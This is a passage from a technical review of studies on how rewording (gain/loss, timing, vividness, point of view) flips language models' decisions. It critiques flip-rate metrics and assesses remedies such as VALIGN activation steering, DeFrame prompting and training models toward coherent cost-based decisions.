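A flip rate counts changes in every direction, whereas a difference in how often models choose an option lets opposite changes cancel out. The voting prompts therefore didn't necessarily have more than twice the effect of a change in point of view. Suppose a model faces 100 decisions, and rewording moves 20 from A to B and another 20 from B to A. The flip rate is 40%, but the share choosing A hasn't changed. If only the first 20 had moved, the flip rate would be 20% and the share choosing A would have fallen by 20 points, so the rewording with the lower flip rate would have the larger shift.

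A large shift may also produce no flips. Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the safe option 97% of the time under gain wording and 70% under loss wording. If each scenario had those rates, the flip rate would be zero despite the 27-point gap.

The baselines also differ. FRAGILE's frames always oppose the model's first answer, which raises the flip rate. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva allow five verdicts, so a change from blaming both people to blaming one counts as a flip. Across all their edits, only 58% of flips changed the verdict on whether the narrator was at fault.

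Comparisons within one study are much safer. On the FRAGILE datasets that include all three kinds of framing, the value-tinted stories moved models' probabilities further than timing words did, by an extra L1 distance of 0.17 for Llama, 0.33 for Mistral and 0.42 for Qwen. To add gain and loss wording to this ranking, researchers would need to give the same models the same decisions under every kind of rewording, score the shifts the same way, and include a paraphrase baseline.

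### Whether models have stable preferences

When rewording changes a model's answer, the new wording may have distorted an existing preference, or the model may not have had a settled preference. The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic argued that people often construct their preferences when asked for them, using whatever the question brings to mind, and language models might do the same.

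The best-known evidence for coherent preferences comes from *Utility Engineering*, which also fitted discounting curves to GPT-4o's choices. It asked models to choose between many pairs of outcomes and found that a single scale of value predicted large models' choices well. Larger models also had fewer circular preferences. A model that answered at random would not produce this pattern.

But a model can answer one kind of question consistently and still give different answers to another kind. For example, it could consistently rank three policies in one order when it reads about lives saved and in the reverse order when it reads about deaths. Each ranking would then fit a different scale of value.

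There is good evidence that the form of the question matters. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva compared three formats: asking for the verdict first, asking for the explanation first, and putting the instructions in the system message. In 35.2% of cases, the three formats did not all produce the same verdict on the same post. When the models received only the post, with no request for a verdict, the share of replies that blamed the narrator fell from 38.2% to 9.2%. A classifier inferred those verdicts from free-form advice, and two human readers chose the same label out of five only 66% of the time, so the exact figures are uncertain. Still, the fall is large, and many of the replies offered only sympathy and practical suggestions.

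*LLMs Contain Multitudes* similarly found that a model's deployment setting affects its preferences more often than rewording does. A preference measured in one setting may be real but still be a poor guide to what the model will choose in another.

### Whether flips gather on close decisions

The evidence may conflict because models have firm preferences on some decisions and are nearly indifferent on others, and rewording mostly affects the second group. If so, a changed choice matters less, because the model had little reason to prefer either option.

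Van Nuenen and Sachdeva asked four models for a verdict on each of 200 posts 15 times. They scored how mixed each model's verdicts on a post were, from 0 (always the same) to 1 (spread evenly over all five possible verdicts). They calculated the score from 14 of the runs and checked whether rewording the post flipped the verdict from the remaining run, so that no answer was used twice. In every model, posts with more mixed verdicts flipped more often. The predicted chance of a flip was 15% to 25% at a score of 0.05 and 35% to 55% at 0.4.

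Flips are more common in uncertain cases, but many also occur elsewhere. The correlations between uncertainty and flip rates ranged from 0.23 to 0.49, so uncertainty accounted for roughly 5% to 24% of the variation in flip rates. (The paper's abstract gives a higher range of correlations, 0.37 to 0.71.) GPT-4.1 gave the same verdict all three times on 96.1% of posts, yet changing the point of view altered 17.2% of its verdicts.

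The verdicts show a similar pattern. "No one at fault" flipped 54.0% of the time and "other party at fault" only 8.9%. Real ambiguity probably explains part of this difference, but "other party at fault" was also by far the most common verdict. Even if a rewording made a model pick a verdict at random in its usual proportions, the common verdict would stay the same more often than the rare ones.

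FRAGILE's figures also suggest that some flips involve more than small changes in probability. With value-tinted stories, Mistral's probabilities moved by about 30 percentage points on average across all decisions, including those that didn't flip. Even if the decisions that didn't flip had moved as far as they could, the average flip would have to be about 46 points. A change that large could start near an even split, but it couldn't also end near one.

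Repeated sampling may be the wrong measure of indifference, though. In the outbreak problem, both programs save 200 people on average, so someone who cared only about that average would be indifferent. Yet GPT-4.1 chose the safe option every time under gain wording. A model can give the same answer every time even when it has almost no reason to prefer it, as a person might always take the left of two identical doors.

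A better test would slightly improve the option the model didn't choose. If the gamble's chance of success rose from one in three to 40%, it would save an average of 240 people. A model that then switched to the gamble under gain wording had only a weak preference for certainty, even if its earlier answers were consistent. If it kept choosing the safe option until the chance reached 70%, its preference was strong, and a reversal under loss wording would be much harder to dismiss as a tie between the options. None of the five studies ran this test, so it is unclear how many of the reversals they found come from weak preferences.

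### Which models took the tests

FRAGILE relies mostly on small open models from 2024. Kim, Bean and colleagues (2026), in *Framing QA*, tested nine models, all open, with 3.8 billion to 70 billion parameters. Chandramouli and Gernand tested six larger models, none from Anthropic, and all six answered without a reasoning step. Anthropic's Opus 5.5, which is newer than any of them, wrote the study's paraphrases but wasn't tested.

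Elkins and Chun tested the newest models named in any of these framing studies, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Wang and Zhang may have tested newer ones among their 82 models, but they list only the model families.

Newer models don't always do better. In Elkins and Chun's test, where 0.00 is a perfect score, GPT-5.1 scored 0.20, but GPT-5.2's results average 0.41 across the seven subject areas, about the same as Claude Sonnet 4.5's 0.44. Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.00, although 12% of its answers were unusable.

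Whether a model reasons may matter more than when it was released. Chandramouli and Gernand cite a comparison of 20 models by Ge and colleagues, in which gain and loss wording swayed the conversational models but not the reasoning models. This resistance may not extend to moral judgments, where the four reasoning models van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested still changed 19.4% of their verdicts. It therefore makes sense to test a reasoning model on the decisions it will face before relying on it.

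## What happens inside the model, and attempts to make its choices stable

To find out how rewording changes a model's choice, which a flip rate doesn't explain, Hwang and colleagues looked at hidden states, the lists of numbers a model computes on the way to an answer. A language model processes text in layers (32 in Llama-3.1-8B), and each layer updates the hidden state at every position in the text. After the last layer, the model multiplies the hidden state by a fixed grid of numbers, the unembedding matrix, to give every possible next word a score called a logit. Words with higher logits are more probable.

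The logit lens applies the model's last step, multiplication by the unembedding matrix W, to earlier layers too. For a hidden state h at some layer, the scores are ℓ(h) = Wh. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts such tools for non-experts, describes the result as the prediction the model would make if it had to make one at that layer.

Hwang and colleagues used the lens at the position where the model gives its answer. For each decision, they calculated how much the framing changed the lead of the option the model had first chosen:

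Δ = (logit of first choice − logit of other option, framed version) − (the same difference, base version).

If the market hall leads the flats by 2.0 in the base version and by 0.5 in the framed one, Δ is 0.5 − 2.0 = −1.5. The study then compared the average Δ at each layer for decisions that flipped with the average for those that didn't.

### What the lens showed

In all three main models, flipped and unflipped decisions look alike through the early and middle layers and separate sharply in the last few. The separation is largest with timing words, at about 1.0 for Qwen and 0.25 for Llama. With value-tinted stories, though, small differences appear from the middle layers onwards.

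The lens also shows which words score highest under each framing. With timing words, these include "immediate" and "instantly" in Mistral and "Out" in Llama, which Hwang and colleagues interpret as signs of urgency and a focus on outcomes. With vivid wording, they include "tie" and "tied" in Llama, which the researchers interpret as ambivalence, and "escape" and "silent" in Mistral. With the value-tinted stories, they are fragments of words in several languages, with no clear theme.

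Some of these words have simpler explanations. The prompt lists "tie" as an allowed answer alongside the two options, so a high score for "tie" may only mean that it was a candidate for the model's answer (the scoring discards "tie" answers). "Out" could be the start of "Output", since the prompt ends with an instruction about the output format. The timing texts contain words like "immediately", and "immediate" is the name of a triage category.

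The separation in the last layers is also less informative than it looks, because sorting decisions by whether they flipped almost guarantees it. The last layer's logits determine the model's choice, and a flip means that the other option now has the higher logit. Where the difference begins is more interesting, but the logit lens is a poor method for finding that.

Earlier layers often store information in a form that the unembedding matrix can't decode. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the logit lens then produces gibberish even when the relevant information is present. A tuned lens reduces this problem by learning a separate translation for each layer. In *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026), the tuned lens was 30% to 36% accurate in the middle layers, compared with only 5% to 8% for the logit lens, and it revealed the process under study six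 layers earlier. Framing may likewise start to affect a choice well before the logit lens can detect it.

Even a perfect reading of the layers would show only a correlation. Words of urgency might appear because they drive the choice, or just because the model has read about urgent things. *PatchLens* notes that a word that ranks highest at one layer may be overwritten later, and that the model may rely on information that never ranks highly. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) urge researchers to consider carefully what they can conclude from the presence of information in a network.

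A researcher could test for a causal link by changing the hidden state and checking whether the choice changes. For example, they could run the base version of the flood decision but replace the hidden state at one layer with the state from the framed version. If the model then switched to the flats, the framing would be affecting the choice through that state.

### How VALIGN works

VALIGN, a three-stage method from Hwang and colleagues, changes the model's hidden state to make its choices stable rather than to locate the effect. The idea is that people with settled values are less easily swayed by how options are presented, so a model with settled values might be too.

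1. **Find a value direction.** The model is asked what values it bases its decisions on, after a system prompt that tells it to step back from the urgency, vividness and emotional pull of a situation and let its core values guide it. The hidden state at the end of this question, with variation due to style removed and its length scaled to one, is the value direction ŵ.
2. **Find the framing directions.** For many scenarios, the researchers subtract the hidden state for the base version from the state for a short-term, long-term, vivid or plain version. A standard statistical method, principal component analysis, then finds the four directions along which these differences vary most, v₁ to v₄.
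3. **Change the state during a decision.** The model gets the same system prompt before each decision. At one layer, VALIGN adds α times the value direction to the hidden state h, where α sets the strength, and then removes whatever lies along the four framing directions.

The new hidden state is

h′ = h + αŵ − Σᵢ [(h + αŵ) · vᵢ] vᵢ.

This made-up example uses two numbers instead of thousands and one framing direction instead of four. Let h = (4, 2) in the base version and (9, 2) in the framed version, with v = (1, 0), ŵ = (0.6, 0.8) and α = 5. Adding αŵ gives (7, 6) and (12, 6). Removing the part along v sets the first number to zero, so both versions become (0, 6) and the framing has no effect at this layer.

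Only the removal step brings the two states closer together. VALIGN adds the same αŵ to both versions, which leaves the difference between them unchanged. The value direction can still affect the flip rate, but only by changing how the later layers respond, for example by giving one answer such a large lead that the framing doesn't change the choice.

VALIGN acts about two-thirds of the way through each model, at layer 22 of 32 in Llama and Mistral and layer 18 of 28 in Qwen. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's suggestion that framing leaves the intermediate representations unchanged and acts only in the final stages. The four framing directions are differences between intermediate representations, and removing them from Llama changes its choices.

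### What each part contributes

Across all three kinds of framing, VALIGN reduced the flip rate from 28.6% to 13.2% for Llama, from 21.9% to 18.2% for Mistral, and from 32.3% to 21.1% for Qwen. An appeal to values in the system prompt, with no change to the hidden states, reduced the rates to 20.8%, 21.0% and 22.0%, respectively. That is about half of VALIGN's reduction for Llama, a quarter for Mistral and more than nine-tenths for Qwen.

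For Llama, the paper reports enough combinations to separate the three parts. The table gives flip rates.

| Version | Value-tinted story | Timing | Vividness |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 39.9% | 30.2% | 17.4% |
| System prompt only | 32.7% | 21.2% | 10.8% |
| System prompt and value direction | 11.9% | 45.6% | 32.5% |
| System prompt and removal of framing directions | 28.7% | 12.5% | 13.2% |
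| Value direction and removal, no system prompt | 23.7% | 39.0% | 31.1% |
| Full VALIGN | 12.8% | 13.3% | 13.4% |

The value direction helps a lot with value-tinted stories, but without the removal step it gives much worse results than no remedy on the other two kinds of framing. Removing the framing directions helps with timing. For vividness, the system prompt alone does better than the full method, contrary to the paper's claim that only the full method achieves the lowest flip rate for every framing.

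VALIGN may also be reducing ordinary instability more than sensitivity to framing. It lowered Llama's rate of flips under vivid wording, even though vivid wording had caused no more flips than a paraphrase did. The paper doesn't report how often models flip on paraphrases when VALIGN is in use, which would settle the question.

Qwen's timing results are also consistent with VALIGN mostly making close decisions less close. Flips with a small shift in probability fell from 16.2% to 0.5% of decisions, while flips with a large shift only fell from 21.7% to 19.1%. The flip rate halved, but the average L1 distance fell by just 15%.

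The paper also reports that Llama-3.1-70B's flip rate fell from 86.1% to 38.2%. The starting figure is probably an error, so the size of this improvement is unreliable.

### Does prompting make matters worse?

Hwang and colleagues say existing remedies consistently make models more sensitive to framing. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised Qwen's overall flip rate from 32.3% to 58.3%. When the models were told to evaluate the options objectively, their flip rates were 50.7% for Llama, 52.3% for Mistral and 53.1% for Qwen.

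These rates are suspiciously close to 50%, which is how often two random choices between two options would disagree. The instruction to be objective raised Mistral's flip rate with vivid wording from 8.6% to 48.7%. The request for objectivity seems unlikely to have made the model that much more sensitive to vivid verbs, so the model may have been choosing nearly at random.

An appendix to the paper suggests a better explanation, which is that such prompts often shift the base answers themselves. Suppose that, whatever the wording, a model picks the market hall when it has to answer at once and the flats when it reasons first. It will appear to flip if a researcher compares its immediate answer to the base version with its reasoned answer to the framed version, but not if both answers follow reasoning.

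The error can be large. Suppose reasoning changes 45% of a model's answers, and framing independently changes 10% of its reasoned answers. Comparing immediate base answers with reasoned framed answers would give a flip rate of 46% (0.45 × 0.9 + 0.55 × 0.1), even though framing alone flips only 10%. The paper doesn't make clear which base answers it used for each remedy, so its high rates can't show that prompting increases sensitivity to framing.

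A fair test needs answers to both the base and framed versions, with and without the remedy. Comparing the base answers with and without the remedy shows how much the remedy itself changes the model's choices, and comparing the base and framed answers under the remedy shows how much framing still changes them. The researcher should also reassign the frames, because a frame chosen to oppose the model's immediate answer may support the answer it gives after reasoning.

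The reasoning test also limited responses to 150 tokens (words or pieces of words), which may have cut some off before the answer. The standard prompt includes an instruction not to explain, and the paper doesn't say whether the reasoning test dropped it.

Not every alternative raised the flip rate. Adding random noise to the hidden states lowered the rate with timing words from 37.9% to 26.7% for Qwen and from 30.2% to 27.0% for Llama. Random noise isn't a sensible way to improve a model's judgment, so a lower flip rate isn't enough to show that a remedy works.

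### Stable answers can be wrong

A model that always answers A gives the same answer to both versions of every decision, so its flip rate is zero. That is lower than VALIGN's flip rate on every kind of framing, even though the model's answers don't depend on the question.

Steering can push a model towards this kind of stability. As α grows, the added value direction makes up more and more of the hidden state, until the state is nearly the same for every decision. The later layers then have little left at that position to distinguish a flood from a court case. (They can still look back at earlier positions in the text, which VALIGN doesn't change.)

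Hwang and colleagues report accuracy, a useful check, for triage and role conflicts. Each cell shows accuracy on framed decisions with VALIGN, then the change in percentage points from accuracy on the same decisions without it.

| Domain and framing | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage, timing | 50.0% (+0.2) | 52.5% (+6.7) | 54.2% (+4.2) |
| Triage, vividness | 50.0% (+8.2) | 53.0% (+1.8) | 45.8% (+2.3) |
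| Role conflicts, value-tinted | 48.1% (−7.9) | 42.1% (−18.8) | 62.4% (+5.6) |
| Role conflicts, timing | 50.4% (−14.3) | 62.4% (−0.4) | 71.4% (+16.5) |
| Role conflicts, vividness | 54.5% (−4.9) | 62.8% (0.0) | 60.2% (+1.2) |

Qwen became more accurate in every row, so a model can become more stable without losing accuracy. But Llama, whose flip rate fell the most, ended up with accuracy close to the 50% expected from guessing. Hwang and colleagues suggest that role conflicts depend on ranking obligations, which may clash with the values VALIGN promotes.

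Another possibility is that Llama always answered A on the triage items. It scored exactly 50.0% under both framings, as a model that always answers A would if every item appears once in each order. This could be a coincidence, since a model guessing at random on 400 items would get exactly half right about 4% of the time. Reporting how often Llama answered A, and whether it chose the same option in both orders, would settle the question.

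### Asking the model to consider the opposite wording

*DeFrame* (Lim, Kim and Whang, 2026) tried to reduce framing effects in tests of social bias. For example, a model might reject the claim that men are more rational than women but accept that women are more emotional than men, though the two claims express a similar stereotype and aren't strictly equivalent. The paper measures the difference between a model's bias scores under positive and negative wording, where zero means no bias. On questions about disability, Llama-3.2-3B scored −13.3 with positive wording and 28.1 with negative wording, a gap of more than 41 points.

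With DeFrame, the model first answers the question as usual. It then rewrites the question with the opposite framing, uses both versions to write a short guideline for answering consistently, and revises its first answer. This takes four calls to the model instead of one. Across eight open models, DeFrame reduced the gap between framings by an average of 92% on BBQ, a benchmark of questions about social stereotypes, and reduced overall bias by 93%. Other prompts for reducing bias often lowered the average bias on the study's other benchmarks but left much of the gap.

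Much of the improvement came from asking the model to revise its answer. For Llama-3.1-8B on the disability questions, revision alone reduced the gap from 12.3 points to 2.1. Adding a guideline raised it to 3.4, and also asking the model to consider the opposite wording lowered it to 0.2. On questions about gender, revision alone made the gap larger, but the full method reduced it from 3.9 to 2.5.

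The BBQ result has the same weakness as a low flip rate. Lim and colleagues used only questions that don't give enough information to answer, so the correct answer is always "Unknown". A model that always gave this answer would show no bias and no gap. BBQ also includes questions that do give enough information, and testing on those too would show whether DeFrame makes a model more consistent or just more likely to answer "Unknown".

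Researchers could adapt DeFrame to the flood decision by having the model swap the near and distant wording between the two options before it revises its choice. Lim and colleagues didn't test timing or vividness. The method would be appropriate only if the scenario fixed the timetable, because otherwise the swapped version would describe different repairs.

### Training a model to use the facts

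In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) used a test that a model can't pass by always giving the same answer. They gave six small models evidence about an uncertain event, such as whether a student will drop out, and asked how likely the event was. In a separate conversation, they gave the model the same evidence, told it how bad each kind of mistake would be, and asked it to choose whether to act.

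If acting needlessly costs c₁ and wrongly holding back costs c₂, the model should act when its probability is at least

p* = c₁/(c₁ + c₂).

In one case, unnecessary support for a student costs 100 and failing to prevent a dropout costs 1,000. The threshold for offering support is 100/1,100, or about 9%, so a model that estimates a 30% risk of dropping out should offer it. If the costs were swapped, the threshold would be about 91%, and the model should not offer support.

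Yamin and colleagues presented each set of costs in eight ways, including as an insurance decision, a bet and a trade, while keeping the threshold the same. Between a quarter and a half of each model's immediate decisions contradicted the probability it had just given. The researchers then trained the models on examples that paired a model's own earlier probability with the action it implied.

Training made the models more consistent. Most of the improvement carried over to subjects they hadn't seen in training, but less so to new kinds of framing. When the researchers left a whole class of framings out of training, such as betting and trading together, models trained to answer directly still made the wrong choice in 16% to 43% of decisions that used those framings. Training on some framings therefore doesn't guarantee stability under others, and a model trained to ignore timing words might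 still react to vivid ones.

The study also gives a reason to doubt that reasoning makes framing effects worse. Without any training, step-by-step reasoning reduced contradictory decisions to between 5% and 8% in three of the larger models. These models could reason for thousands of tokens, and the stated costs gave them something definite to calculate, which FRAGILE's dilemmas usually lack.

In another part of the study, the researchers replaced one or both costs with irrelevant text of the same length, making it impossible to work out the right action. When answering directly, untrained models identified what was missing, or that nothing was, in only 11% to 43% of cases. After training, the figure was 85% for one model and at least 93% for the other five. A similar skill would help in a case like the flood, where a model could say it needs to know when each repair would finish instead of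 guessing from phrases like "over time".

The training targets came from the models' own probabilities, so a model can pass the test even if its estimates are badly wrong. If it estimates a student's risk of dropping out at 5% when the true risk is 50%, it will withhold support under all eight framings.
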